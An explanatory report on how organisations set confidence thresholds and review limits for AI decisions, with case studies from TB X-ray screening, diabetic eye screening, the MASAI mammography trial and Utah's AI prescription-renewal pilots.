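$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\bigr|$$

where $n_b$ is the number of cases in group $b$ and $N$ is the total. The skin cancer software had an error of 0.039, or about four percentage points on average. It was slightly overconfident in its most confident group, which is the worst place for it, since the AI decides those cases alone.

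A badly calibrated model can still be good at ranking cases. *A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Multimodal Biomedical Machine Learning* describes a model for breast cancer data with a large calibration error of 0.173. Yet its accuracy rose from 78.7% on all cases to 93.9% on the half it was most confident about. A hospital could use a model like this if it set the threshold for human review from measured errors and ignored the model's stated confidence percentages.

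With a language model, developers first have to decide what counts as its confidence. They can prompt it for a percentage, use the probabilities it assigns to possible answers, or train a small additional program, called a probe, to estimate confidence from the model's internal activity. They can check any of these against known answers. In tests on competition mathematics, *Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that a model's stated percentages were coarse and that a probe gave finer control. If a model only gives 80%, 90% or 95%, moving the threshold from 91% to 94% doesn't change which cases go to a person, and moving it to 96% sends them all.

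Developers also have to check confidence in the whole decision. Lonkar warns that good calibration for each fragment of text doesn't guarantee good calibration for a document. If a program has a 99% chance of reading each of a form's 20 fields correctly, and its errors are independent, it reads the whole form correctly only 82% of the time.

### Learning to defer

The version of Chow's rule with fallible reviewers uses the same reviewer error rate for every case. But a doctor may be excellent at the cases that confuse the software, or just as confused by them. Learning to defer estimates both error rates for each case. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (2026) traces the method to work by Madras and colleagues in 2018 and by Mozannar and Sontag in 2020. One common way to do it is:

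1. Collect past cases with the correct answer, the AI's answer, and the answer a person gave without seeing the AI's.
2. Train a second model to predict, from the features of a case, how likely the AI and the person each are to be wrong.
3. Add the cost of the person's time, $c/L$, to the person's chance of error.
4. Send each new case to whichever of the two has the lower total.

Suppose, as before, that 2 percentage points are added to the doctor's chance of error to account for the doctor's time. If the AI has a 10% chance of error on a blurred scan and the doctor has a 15% chance, the case stays with the AI, although a rule based only on the AI's uncertainty would have referred it. If the AI has a 4% chance of error and the doctor has a 1% chance, the case goes to the doctor.

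The method requires a lot from the hospital. *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) lists assumptions that include recorded expert answers for the training cases, a stable mix of cases, and experts who stay available and don't change. If half the radiologists leave and new ones replace them, the second model will send cases to people it has no data on.

### Tests on real scans

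*Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, 2022) describes the best-known early test, a system from Google's researchers called CoDoC. CoDoC receives only the diagnostic AI's score, not the image. It uses past cases to estimate how often the AI and the clinicians are right at each score, and smooths the estimates because cancers are rare. It then refers patients whose scores fall in the range where clinicians do better.

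The researchers tested CoDoC on old mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had cancer. Compared with the usual two readers, CoDoC with those readers as backup reduced false alarms by 25% and clinicians' workload by 66%, while finding as many cancers. On chest X-rays for tuberculosis, it reduced false alarms by 5% to 15% with three of five commercial AI products. With the other two, no referral rule based on the AI's score could have helped significantly. Routing works only if the AI and the clinicians err on different cases and the score shows which cases those are. Google DeepMind (2023) called the settings "hypothetical", since no patient's care depended on the system.

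A Dutch study from 2025 used a simpler rule, under which the AI decides only when it is certain and two radiologists read everything else. The researchers chose the thresholds on half of 41,469 mammography exams and tested them on the other half. RSNA's *AI Hybrid Strategy Improves Mammogram Interpretation* (2025) reports that the AI alone could read 38% of exams. Under the rule, cancer detection was 6.6 per 1,000, compared with 6.7 for two radiologists, and women were called back at nearly the same rate. The AI alone would have made 19% of the decisions to call a woman back, but most women want at least one radiologist to read their mammogram. This study also used old exams.

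Sun, Strong and Noble (2026), in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data*, tested learning to defer on 324 chest X-rays, using answers from real radiologists, which earlier work had mostly simulated. The AI alone, the radiologists alone, and the radiologists with AI advice were each right about 92% of the time. Ordinary learning to defer, which sends each case to either the AI or a radiologist, also scored 92.0%, so routing did not improve accuracy. Adding a third option, a radiologist with the AI's advice, raised accuracy to 97.5%, with 38.2% of cases going to a person.

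One of the rules that reached 97.5% used only the name of the disease. It assigns each disease to the AI, a radiologist, or a radiologist with advice, so a hospital could print the rule as a table and check it. But the result needs repeating on more patients. Sun and colleagues also had to pool the radiologists' answers into one imaginary expert, whereas a hospital would have to refer each patient to an actual radiologist.

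### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control, which Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, introduced, sets the threshold without trusting the AI's percentages. The organisation first chooses a maximum error level, $\alpha$, by one of the methods for setting acceptable limits. Then it:

1. takes $n$ past cases with known answers that the AI wasn't trained on;
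2. counts, for each possible threshold, the cases that the AI would have decided alone and got wrong;
3. picks the threshold that leaves the most cases to the AI while

$$\frac{\text{errors} + 1}{n + 1} \le \alpha$$

The added 1 allows for the possibility that the next case is an error. With 1,999 past cases and a limit of 1%, the AI may have made up to 19 errors, because (19 + 1) / (1,999 + 1) is 1%. At the same limit, with fewer than 99 past cases, every case goes to a person even if the AI has made no errors.

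The guarantee is that errors by the AI acting alone will make up at most 1% of cases on average. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that this average is taken over both the new cases and the choice of past cases, so a hospital with an unlucky sample can exceed 1%.

The 1% is also a share of all cases, not just those the AI keeps, so if the AI keeps only 20% of cases, the guarantee allows it to get 5% of those wrong. *CORA* (2026), which applies the method to software that operates a mobile phone, says a 1% limit means that no more than 1% of the software's autonomous actions are harmful, but its formula doesn't guarantee that.

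Limiting the error rate among the kept cases is harder. A stricter threshold can raise that rate by removing mostly right answers, and the original proof doesn't cover this. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) gives a guarantee that does, but it adds an allowance to the limit. The allowance is usually small if the AI ranks cases well.

### When the patients change

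All these guarantees assume that new cases come from the same mix as past ones. Suppose an AI acting alone makes errors in 0.5% of adults' cases and 10% of children's. If 5% of patients are children, the overall rate is just under 1% and the clinic meets its limit. If the share of children rises to 30%, the rate goes up to 3.35%, although neither the AI nor the threshold has changed.

Choosing a new threshold with cases from the new population restores the average, but it may not protect the people who most need review. *A Deployment Audit of Release-Side Risk in Conformal Triage under Prevalence Shift* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) applied a model that predicts which lung cancer patients will die within two years to a group with fewer deaths (28 among 123 patients). A related conformal method with a 10% limit, using the original scores, sent every patient's case to a person.

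After the researchers corrected the scores for the lower death rate, only 42.5% of patients needed review. The method still met its overall target, since its predicted outcomes included the true one for about 91% of patients. But among the patients who died, it had cleared 39% without human review. It could do this and still meet the target because the patients who died were only 23% of the group. If errors affected 10% of all patients and all fell on those who died, they could affect 44% of them.

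Setting a separate threshold for patients who died reduced the 39% to 1.7%, but only by sending 95.6% of patients to review. This threshold needed at least nine deaths among the patients used to set it, but the samples of 31 patients contained about seven on average. Until the hospital has recorded more deaths, the only safe threshold is one that sends nearly every patient to review.

A similar gap can appear without any change in the patients. *When accuracy hides risk* (2026) tested AI that analyzes videos of gallbladder surgery and confirms when the surgeon has a safe view of what to cut. When wrong confirmations were limited to 10% overall, the rate was still 17% to 21% on videos that experts disagreed about. A stricter rule, which included a separate limit for these disputed videos, kept every measured error rate below 6%. But for one version of the AI, adding that limit reduced the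 share of safe views it confirmed in time from 33.2% to 10.7%.

### What reaches the reviewer

Referral by uncertainty can't catch an error that the AI is confident about. The Dutch mammography rule would have missed one such cancer, in a 52-year-old woman. The AI rated her scan as low risk with high certainty, so no radiologist would have seen it. In the actual screening, the first radiologist also missed the cancer, and the second found it. Referring more cases is an inefficient way to find such errors, because thousands of correct answers have similar scores. A hard stop can catch some of them, and random checks can show how common they are.

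Reviewers receive an unrepresentative sample of cases. In *Too Much of the Same*, Pesenti, Teso and colleagues (2026) applied three referral methods to chest X-rays, where collapsed lungs made up about 3% of the training images. When the methods referred 10% of all cases, those referrals included between 38% and 48% of the collapsed lungs.

The researchers then tested whether a skewed queue affects the people working through it. They asked 226 volunteers to sort 150 pictures of galaxies into smooth and not smooth. With an even mix, people classified 72% of the smooth galaxies correctly. When 90% of the pictures were smooth, they classified 62% of the smooth galaxies correctly, although the pictures came from the same pool. Accuracy on the galaxies that were not smooth also fell when those were the majority.

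This is surprising because studies of airport screeners and radiologists have found that people miss rare things. One possible explanation is that people expect a mix of answers and begin to doubt themselves after a long run of the same one. The volunteers weren't experts and nobody had told them what mix to expect, so radiologists may behave differently.

An organisation that uses Chow's rule should measure the reviewer's error rate on referred cases. If reviewers get 3% of ordinary cases wrong but 12% of referred ones, the threshold in the earlier example should be 14%, not 5%.

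### When the queue is full

So far, the threshold has determined how many cases go to a person. In practice, it's often the number of available people that determines the threshold. Suppose an office gets 2,000 cases a day and has a well-calibrated AI:

| AI's chance of error | Cases per day | Expected AI errors |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 1,400 | 7 |
| 3% | 300 | 9 |
| 8% | 200 | 16 |
| 25% | 100 | 25 |

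With the same costs as before and reviewers who are wrong 3% of the time, the office should refer everything above 5%, or 300 cases. A clerk can review 30 cases a day, as in the earlier staffing example, so the office needs ten clerks. With fewer, it can only review the riskiest cases:

| Clerks | Cases reviewed | Who gets a review | Errors left per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | Everyone at 8% or 25% | 25 |
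| 5 | 150 | Everyone at 25%, a quarter of those at 8% | 32.5 |
| 3 | 90 | Nine-tenths of those at 25% | 37.2 |
| 0 | 0 | Nobody | 57 |

With five clerks, the threshold is effectively 8%. Under Chow's rule, that threshold would be right only if a review cost 50, but it costs 20. Another clerk could review 30 more of the 8% cases a day and prevent 1.5 errors. That would save 1,500 a day, and the reviews would cost 600. The office should hire another clerk, but it may not notice the need if it records only that the queue is under control.

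The same clerks also review cases that trigger a hard stop. If 60 cases a day go to a person because a record is missing, the five clerks have time for only 90 uncertain ones. Busy days also raise the threshold. If the number of cases at 8% and 25% doubles, even ten clerks will have to let 300 of the 8% cases through.

Some organisations deliberately fix the review workload, for example by always sending staff the 5% of cases with the highest predicted risk. *Calibrated early-warning models with fairness auditing and selective prediction* calls this capacity-based alerting. It makes staffing predictable, but how high a case's chance of error must be to get a review then depends on who else applied that day.

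Lonkar proposes fixing the error limits and the reviewers' capacity before testing, then looking for a threshold that satisfies both. If there isn't one, the system isn't ready to decide any cases alone, and the organisation can't relax the threshold after seeing the results. It can still hire more reviewers, accept fewer cases or make people wait, but a patient whose prescription runs out while waiting may be worse off than one who got a slightly riskier automatic answer.

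## Thresholds in screening programmes

Programmes that screen for tuberculosis (TB), diabetic eye disease and breast cancer have set numerical limits on the errors they accept and numerical thresholds for when a person takes over. The software's role varies. It can replace the person who reads a chest X-ray for TB, and it can give a diabetic patient an eye screening result by itself. In a Swedish breast cancer trial, it determined whether one or two radiologists read each scan.

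### Software that reads chest X-rays

Health services missed about 2.6 million of the people who developed TB in 2023. Around half of the people found to have TB in national surveys report no symptoms, so screening teams X-ray people who feel well, often in places with no radiologist. Software gives each X-ray a score, usually from 0 to 100 or from 0 to 1. If the score is above the threshold, the team asks the person for a sputum sample, which a laboratory tests for TB.

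WHO (2021) recommended that programmes may use software that reads X-rays for tuberculosis (TB) "in place of human readers" for people aged 15 and over. The recommendation is conditional, and WHO rated the evidence as low certainty. According to the *Summary of the evidence and rationale*, WHO's expert group compared three products, each set to find 90% of TB cases, with people reading the same X-rays. The accuracy of both the software and the human readers varied a lot from place to place, and the ranges overlapped so much that the group saw little difference between them.

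That comparison may have overstated how well human readers perform in practice, because in many clinics a general practitioner reads the X-rays and may be less skilled than the readers in the studies. But it counted only TB, and a radiologist might also notice a tumour. The group had no data on how well the software tells other lung diseases apart.

In a draft specification, WHO (2024) asks companies that want their software on its approved list to compare it with at least three radiologists and with laboratory results. It rejects studies that only measure agreement with human readers, which is sensible because software can agree with a radiologist who is wrong. *WHO approves six software products for the computer-aided detection of TB* (2025), a notice republished by the European patient group EATG, reports that the six products have met WHO's performance standards.

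### Where the 90% comes from

WHO's *Target product profiles for tuberculosis screening tests* (2025) sets accuracy targets for any new screening test, whether or not it uses AI:

| Type of test | Minimum sensitivity and specificity | Ideal sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|
| The only test before the laboratory | 90% and 80% | 95% and 95% |
| One of two tests before the laboratory | 90% and 60% | 95% and 85% |
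| A cheap test for places that are hard to reach | 60% and 98% | 70% and 98% |

WHO derived these targets from its goals for a whole programme. Screening and laboratory testing together should find at least 60% of the people with TB (50% under the minimum targets for the cheap test), and about 5% of the people sent for a laboratory test should have the disease. The minimum targets are meant for populations where 1% of people have TB, and the ideal ones for populations where 0.25% do.

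The 5% TB prevalence among people tested matters because laboratory tests make mistakes too. If 50 of every 1,000 people tested have TB, a test with 90% sensitivity and 98% specificity would give 45 correct positive results and 19 false ones, so about 70% of the people who test positive would have TB. If only ten in 1,000 have it, that falls to about 31%, and most of the people who start treatment don't need it.

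Suppose 1,000 people are screened and ten of them have TB. A test that just meets the first minimum target flags nine of the ten and 198 of the others, so about 4% of the people it flags have TB, which is close to the 5%. If only 0.25% of the people screened had TB, that share would fall to about 1%, which is why the ideal specificity is so much higher. Setting a fixed goal this way is better than picking a round number, though WHO still had to decide that finding 60% of cases was enough.

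### Why one threshold doesn't work everywhere

The targets don't specify which score to use as the threshold. A score of 50 doesn't mean a 50% chance of TB, and its meaning can change between versions of the same product. In a South African screening programme, three successive versions of one product were about equally accurate, but their best thresholds were 40, 47 and 20. A clinic that installed the newest version and left the threshold at 47 would probably have missed many more cases.

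How well a threshold works also depends on who is being screened. TB often leaves fainter signs on the X-rays of people with HIV. *Implementation of Digital Chest X-Ray with Computer-Aided Detection for Tuberculosis Screening* reports that among patients with advanced HIV in Mozambique, screening at the manufacturer's recommended threshold of 0.5 missed 58 of 116 people with TB.

Sung, Kitonsa and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of universal and stratified computer-aided detection thresholds*, analysed results from 52,835 people in Uganda. They estimated that a threshold of 0.5 detects 79.1% of TB cases, while a threshold of 0.1 detects 89.9% and still correctly rules out TB in 83.6% of people without it. The lower threshold would almost meet WHO's minimum for a single screening test.

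However, the Ugandan estimate depends on a guess about how many of the 43,886 people who scored below 0.1 had TB, because the programme didn't ask them for sputum. The researchers assumed 0.1%, or about 44 people. If the true figure was 0.3%, the estimated national rate, then about 132 had TB and the lower threshold finds only 74.5% of cases. Any programme that tests only the people its software flags has this problem.

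Sung and colleagues also tried separate thresholds by age and sex. A man under 40 with a score of 0.47 had about the same chance of TB as a woman of 40 or over with a score of 0.89. Separate thresholds made the rule more complicated and raised sensitivity only slightly, from 75.0% to 76.9%, without increasing false alarms.

### Setting a local threshold

WHO's *Determining the local calibration of computer-assisted detection (CAD) thresholds and other parameters*, a 2021 toolkit, describes how a programme can choose its own threshold. In the more thorough version, the programme:

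1. picks the setting where it will use the software, such as prisons or a city hospital;
2. X-rays everyone there who is eligible for screening and records their scores;
3. tests everyone's sputum, whatever their score;
4. works out the cases found, the cases missed and the cost of laboratory tests at each possible threshold;
5. chooses a threshold that fits its aims and budget.

After that, WHO advises programmes to keep checking the software against human readers and laboratory results.

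The third step removes the guesswork in the Ugandan study, but it is expensive. To measure a sensitivity of $p$ to within five percentage points, the programme needs about

$$n = \frac{1.96^2 \times p(1-p)}{0.05^2}$$

people with TB. If $p$ is 90%, that is 138 people. Where 2% of the population has TB, finding them means testing 6,900 people, and where 0.5% has it, 27,600.

A cheaper version uses past patients whose TB status is already known and needs only 138 people with TB and 138 without. But patients from a TB clinic are usually sicker than people with TB in the community, so their disease is easier to see on an X-ray. A threshold based on those patients could miss a lot of early disease.

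WHO illustrates how much the choice of threshold matters with a hypothetical prison system in which about 3,000 prisoners have TB and each laboratory test costs $20. A threshold of 10 misses only 14 of the cases, but the tests cost $1.83 million, and nearly 89,000 of them are for people without TB. A threshold of 99 reduces the cost to about $63,000 but misses 93% of the cases. WHO warns that the cost of unnecessary tests is easy to see in a table of these results, while the consequences of missed cases are "less concrete". A team with a tight budget could easily give too much weight to the cost of testing.

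Many programmes can't afford a study like this. The Stop TB Partnership's training course, *Introduction to Threshold Selection*, also describes adjusting the threshold as results come in, or keeping the one the manufacturer recommends ("set and forget"). According to the course, only the manufacturer can change the threshold in the software, so a programme that knows its threshold is wrong has to ask the company to change it.

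### What the choice meant in Manila

*Computer-aided detection pragmatic threshold calibration in TB active case finding* (Carnimeo, Phillips and colleagues, 2026) describes a programme that adjusted its threshold during screening. A truck with an X-ray machine visited Tondo, a poor and very crowded district of Manila. The team first set the software's threshold at 25. At that setting, it would refer about 35% of people, the same share as the radiologists had referred, but not necessarily the same people.

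Each day the laboratory could handle 30 referrals from the software and the truck could screen up to 87 people, so a referral rate of 35% was also the most the programme could manage. After two weeks the software was referring 37.5% of people, and the team raised the threshold to 28. Eight months later they raised it to 32. The table shows what different thresholds would have meant for the people who scored 28 or more. The last column compares each row with the one below it.

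| Threshold | Laboratory tests | TB cases found | Cases missed | Extra tests per extra case found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28 | 2,218 | 340 | 0 | 57 |
| 32 | 1,816 | 333 | 7 | 30 |
| 40 | 1,255 | 314 | 26 | 10 |
| 60 (manufacturer's) | 639 | 252 | 88 | – |

The manufacturer's threshold would have missed 26% of these cases. Lowering the threshold from 60 to 40 finds 62 more people and takes about ten tests for each, which is very good value. Lowering it from 32 to 28 finds seven more and takes 57 tests for each, or about $1,150 per person found at WHO's example price of $20 a test. Whether that is too much depends on what else the programme could do with the money and on how many other people an untreated patient would infect.

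Staff told the researchers that missing a few people was acceptable because anyone with TB would keep having symptoms and would probably be diagnosed later. This is less reassuring in a district where, according to the same interviews, people often move away. The "missed" column also leaves out people with TB who scored below 28, because the programme tested them only if they had symptoms or a radiologist overruled the software.

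Under the symptom rule, anyone with a long cough, fever or weight loss gave sputum regardless of their score. WHO's toolkit suggests other ways to involve people, such as having a reader check every abnormal X-ray and 10% of the normal ones. It also allows a programme to use no human reader. People who are wrongly flagged then still get a laboratory test before treatment, but nobody checks the X-rays that the software classes as normal.

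### An eye test with no specialist

In April 2018 the FDA authorised IDx-DR, the first autonomous AI system for diabetic eye screening in the United States. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes, and the software reads the pictures. If it finds more than mild retinopathy, the patient should see an eye specialist, and if it doesn't, the patient should have another test in 12 months (American Academy of Ophthalmology, 2018).

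The trial behind this decision enrolled 900 people with diabetes who had no history of retinopathy. It judged the software against expert graders in Wisconsin, whose readings were treated as correct. According to Digital Diagnostics, which makes the system, the graders had wider, three-dimensional photographs and detailed scans of the retina, which gave them more information than the software had.

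The trial's goals, set in advance, were a sensitivity above 85% and a specificity above 82.5%. The software reached 87.2% and 90.7%. It missed about 25 of the 198 people with more than mild retinopathy.

The specificity result is convincing because its whole confidence interval (88.3% to 92.7%) is above the goal. The interval for sensitivity runs from 81.8% to 91.2%, so the true figure could well be below the 85% goal. This interval is wider because the trial had far fewer ill patients than healthy ones. IDx-DR would have failed if the rule had required the whole interval to be above the goal.

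### Pictures the software can't read

The software also has to recognise pictures that are too poor to grade. Staff can retake them, after widening the pupils with eye drops if necessary. A patient whose pictures are still unreadable needs an examination by a specialist, much as in Scotland.

In the trial, the software could grade 96.1% of patients. This figure needs its own limit, because a company could make its software look more accurate by having it reject every difficult picture. The consultancy Innolitics (2022) has published the FDA file for a 2022 update, which shows a small version of this trade-off. On the same 850 patients, sensitivity rose from 87.37% to 87.69% and specificity from 89.53% to 90.07%, but the share of patients the software could grade fell from 96.35% to 95.18%, leaving ten more people without a result. The changes are too small to matter much, but a buyer who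 saw only the sensitivity and specificity would think that the update had no drawback.

In 2026, whether software may give a patient the all-clear depends on where the patient lives. The FDA has authorised several autonomous systems, and Scotland also lets software clear patients, but in May 2026 the UK NSC still didn't recommend automated grading for England. The tests applied also differ. IDx-DR had to exceed fixed performance goals, while the evidence before the UK NSC is based on comparisons between products and the first human grader.

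### One radiologist or two

In Sweden, as in much of Europe, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could make most second readings unnecessary. The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* reports that between April 2021 and December 2022 the researchers randomly assigned 53,043 women to screening with AI and 52,872 to the usual two readers.

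In a trial run by Lund University researchers, the AI gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists, according to the university. The trial therefore can't separate the effect of dropping the second reader from the effect of the marks.

The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are cancers missed at the last screening and diagnosed before the next one. Some were visible on the mammogram but were missed, while others grew afterwards. The rate is a good test of a screening method because it measures how often the method fails to help women, including those given an all-clear.

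The researchers set a non-inferiority margin of 20%, so the AI method would pass if they could rule out an interval cancer rate more than 1.2 times the usual one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, published the final results, which epocrates' *AI-assisted mammography matches standard double reading in major screening trial* (2026) summarises:

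| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |

The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The AI method narrowly passed, as the top of the interval was just below the limit of 1.2. The cancer news site ecancer reported that AI "reduces the rate of breast cancer diagnosis by 12%" in the years after screening. The trial didn't establish a reduction, because the difference was about 11 women out of more than 100,000 and the confidence interval ranged from a 35% fall to an 18% rise.

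The saving in work is much clearer. Screen reading fell by 44% in an earlier report of the trial, according to a Femtech Insider article based on information from the software's maker. That is about 11 readings for every ten women, compared with 20 under the usual method. The trial's lead author, Jessie Gommers, said in a Lancet news release quoted by AJMC (2026) that the results could justify using AI to ease the pressure on radiologists.

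### Taking the last reader away

At least one radiologist read every mammogram in MASAI, so the trial can't show whether low-risk scans need a human reader. The Dutch study that let AI decide some cases alone had promising results, but it used old mammograms, so it couldn't show what would have happened to a woman whose cancer the AI had missed.

A trial in which software cleared mammograms without a radiologist would have to be very large. MASAI included more than 100,000 women and could barely rule out a 20% increase in interval cancers. Ruling out a 10% increase would take nearly four times as many women. A screening committee might reasonably want to rule out the smaller increase before allowing this, because no radiologist would be there to catch the software's mistakes.

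The UK is still testing whether one specialist with AI can safely do the work of two, in a trial with nearly 700,000 women that the government announced in February 2025.

### Harms outside the limits

| Programme | Who set the limit | Compared with | What people still do | Harms the limit leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TB software | WHO set accuracy targets, and each programme sets its threshold | Laboratory tests and human readers | Test everyone flagged before treatment | Other lung diseases; infections passed on by missed patients |
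| IDx-DR | The trial's plan, before an FDA decision | Expert graders with better images | Take the pictures and examine referred patients | Other eye diseases; referred patients who never see a specialist |
| MASAI | The researchers | Two radiologists | Read every mammogram and decide who needs more tests | Overdiagnosis; deaths from breast cancer |

Some of these gaps are easy to overlook because the software can meet its limit while the patient still ends up worse off. For example, a patient whom IDx-DR correctly flags may still go blind if they can't afford to see a specialist, but the case counts as a success under the trial's measure.

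Overdiagnosis is harder to deal with. In breast screening, it means finding a real cancer that would never have caused trouble in the woman's lifetime. The cancer counts as a correct detection when sensitivity is calculated, but she may have surgery and radiotherapy for nothing, and no one can tell afterwards that she didn't need them.

The MASAI figures imply that screening found about 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without, an increase of 29%. But there were only about 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000 with AI, so most of the extra 1.4 cancers must be ones that wouldn't have appeared before the next screening round. Some were probably dangerous cancers found early, and some may have been harmless.

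Sensitivity can't distinguish between finding dangerous cancers early and finding harmless ones. If the AI had found the same extra cancers and the interval cancer rate hadn't fallen, sensitivity would still have risen from about 74% to 78%. A limit on interval cancers doesn't help either, because finding harmless cancers doesn't increase the number of interval cancers. The researchers could learn more by following both groups through later screening rounds. If the AI mostly found dangerous cancers early, later rounds should find fewer cancers in the women who had AI screening. If the total number of cancers found in that group stays higher than in the other group for many years, overdiagnosis becomes the more likely explanation.

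## Utah's prescription pilots: review reduced in stages

Utah lets companies test AI systems that renew prescriptions, and its agreements with the companies specify in advance when doctors may stop checking every case. Because a renewal seldom has a right answer to check against, Utah measures how often doctors agree with the AI. Legion Health, whose system renews psychiatric drugs, must reach a set agreement rate in each of the first two stages, but Doctronic, which started earlier and covers far more drugs, has no such requirement.

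### Waiving the rules

State and federal laws let only licensed professionals prescribe. In 2024 Utah's legislature created an Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which can suspend some state rules for a company that wants to test a product those rules would block.

The parties signed the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* in October 2025, despite the word "draft" in its title. It gives Doctronic 12 months, with one possible extension of up to 12 more. During that time, the state's licensing division won't act against the company for letting software authorise prescription renewals. It also won't discipline a doctor whose only part in a renewal is to be its named prescriber, even if the software makes a mistake. Injured patients can still sue, and either the state or the company can end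 the agreement at any time.

Utah can't waive federal law. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA is supposed to oversee AI that directly affects medical care, and that some experts think Doctronic's system falls in that category. The company treats its AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and its executives wouldn't say whether they had asked the FDA for permission. The pilot therefore depends on the FDA not intervening, and Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the agency has signalled that it doesn't plan to.

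### From pill bottle to pharmacy

A Doctronic patient proves their identity online and photographs a pill bottle or an old label. The system looks up the prescription in Surescripts, a national prescription database, and sends the case to a doctor if it finds a newer prescription with a different dose. Then a chatbot asks about the patient's condition, side effects, other medicines, allergies and recent blood tests. It either renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a Doctronic doctor. Patients can ask for a doctor at any point, and pharmacists can send any renewal back to a doctor. A renewal costs $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

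The AI can renew prescriptions for the 192 drugs listed in the agreement, from vitamin D to blood thinners, but it can't start a new drug, change a dose or renew controlled substances. According to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), the list excludes injections, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The claim about monitoring is doubtful, because the list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid drug that patients need blood tests to use safely.

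Legion's agreement covers only psychiatric drugs that patients take long term, such as common antidepressants, according to a summary by the Utah Department of Commerce. It excludes benzodiazepines, antipsychotics and controlled substances. The AI must pass the patient to a clinician at once if it detects suicidal thoughts, signs of mania, severe side effects or pregnancy, or if the patient asks for a person.

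### Who counts towards the first 250

Both agreements reduce review in three stages:

| Stage | When doctors check | Doctronic | Legion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Before the prescription goes out | First 250 patients; no set agreement rate | First 250 requests; over 98% agreement |
| 2 | Afterwards | Next 1,000 patients; no set agreement rate | Next 1,000 requests; over 99% agreement |
| 3 | Afterwards, for a sample | 5% to 10% of renewals each month | A random sample each month |

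Published accounts disagree about whether the first 250 in Doctronic's pilot are prescriptions or patients. The Association of Health Care Journalists (2026), citing Politico, reported that doctors would review the first 250 prescriptions in each drug class, and Nonalgorithmic reports something similar. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum, refers to the first 250 patients. The count is of patients, according to the signed agreement, which uses the phrase "the first 250 patients" twice and contains no separate count for each class.

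The office's director can amend the plan in writing, so the state may have switched to a count by class later. About seven months into the pilot, doctors were still checking every renewal, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. That slow pace would fit a switch, but the state may instead have kept full review longer than the agreement requires.

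Counting by class would be a much better rule. Doctors would check 250 prescriptions in each of the agreement's nine drug classes before that class could move to the next stage, or 2,250 in total. With 250 patients spread over 192 drugs, there is little more than one patient per drug on average, unless patients renew several drugs each. Doctors could finish the first stage without seeing any requests for some of the blood thinners.

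Legion's count of requests has a different weakness, because one patient with three prescriptions could supply three of the 250.

Accounts of Doctronic's second stage differ too. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will check 10% of cases, whereas the agreement requires doctors to review every renewal for the next 1,000 patients. If each patient has one renewal and the checks find no serious errors, the rule of three would put the true rate of serious errors below about 0.3% after 1,000 checks, but only below about 3% after 100.

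### Passing by luck

To exceed 98% in 250 requests, Legion needs at least 246 agreements, so it can have four disagreements and still pass. In the second stage, 1,000 requests at over 99% allow nine. If $a$ is the system's true agreement rate and the cases are independent, its chance of passing the first stage is

$$\sum_{k=0}^{4} \binom{250}{k}(1-a)^k a^{250-k}$$

For a system with a true agreement rate of 97%, this comes to 12.8%, or about one chance in eight.

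| True agreement rate | Chance of passing stage 1 | Chance of passing stage 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 97% | 13% | Almost none |
| 98% | 44% | Under 1% |
| 99% | 89% | 46% |
| 99.5% | 99% | 97% |

A system that doctors agree with 97% of the time would almost certainly fail the second stage, but during that stage its prescriptions would go to pharmacies before any doctor saw them. It would reach the tenth disagreement, which means failure, after about 330 requests on average. If the state waited for all 1,000 reviews before acting, patients would receive about 30 renewals that a doctor disagreed with. The state's summary of Legion's agreement doesn't specify whether the AI has to stop at the tenth disagreement.

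The summary also doesn't define "agreement". Doctors can disagree with the AI because it renewed a drug it shouldn't have, or because it sent them a case it could have handled. If both kinds of disagreement count, a very cautious AI could fail. If only renewals count, a company could pass more easily by having its AI refer every difficult case, though the AI would then save doctors less work.

### Five months of Doctronic results

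Doctronic's agreement lists what the company must measure in the first stage, including how often the AI approves requests and how often doctors agree with it. The agreement sets no pass mark for any of these measures. The state has since told its medical licensing board that Doctronic must show "consistent safety" before the second stage, which leaves officials free to decide what counts as consistent.

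Doctronic's proposal, attached to the agreement, cited a study of 500 online urgent-care visits in which the AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's 99.2% of the time. The company's two founders were among the study's authors. The first results from the pilot, which the state published in May 2026, were lower:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| AI recommended renewal | 72% of cases |
| First doctor agreed with the renewal | 91% of recommended renewals |
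| First or second doctor agreed with the renewal | 97% of recommended renewals |
| Doctor agreed that the AI was right to refer the case | 69% of referred cases |

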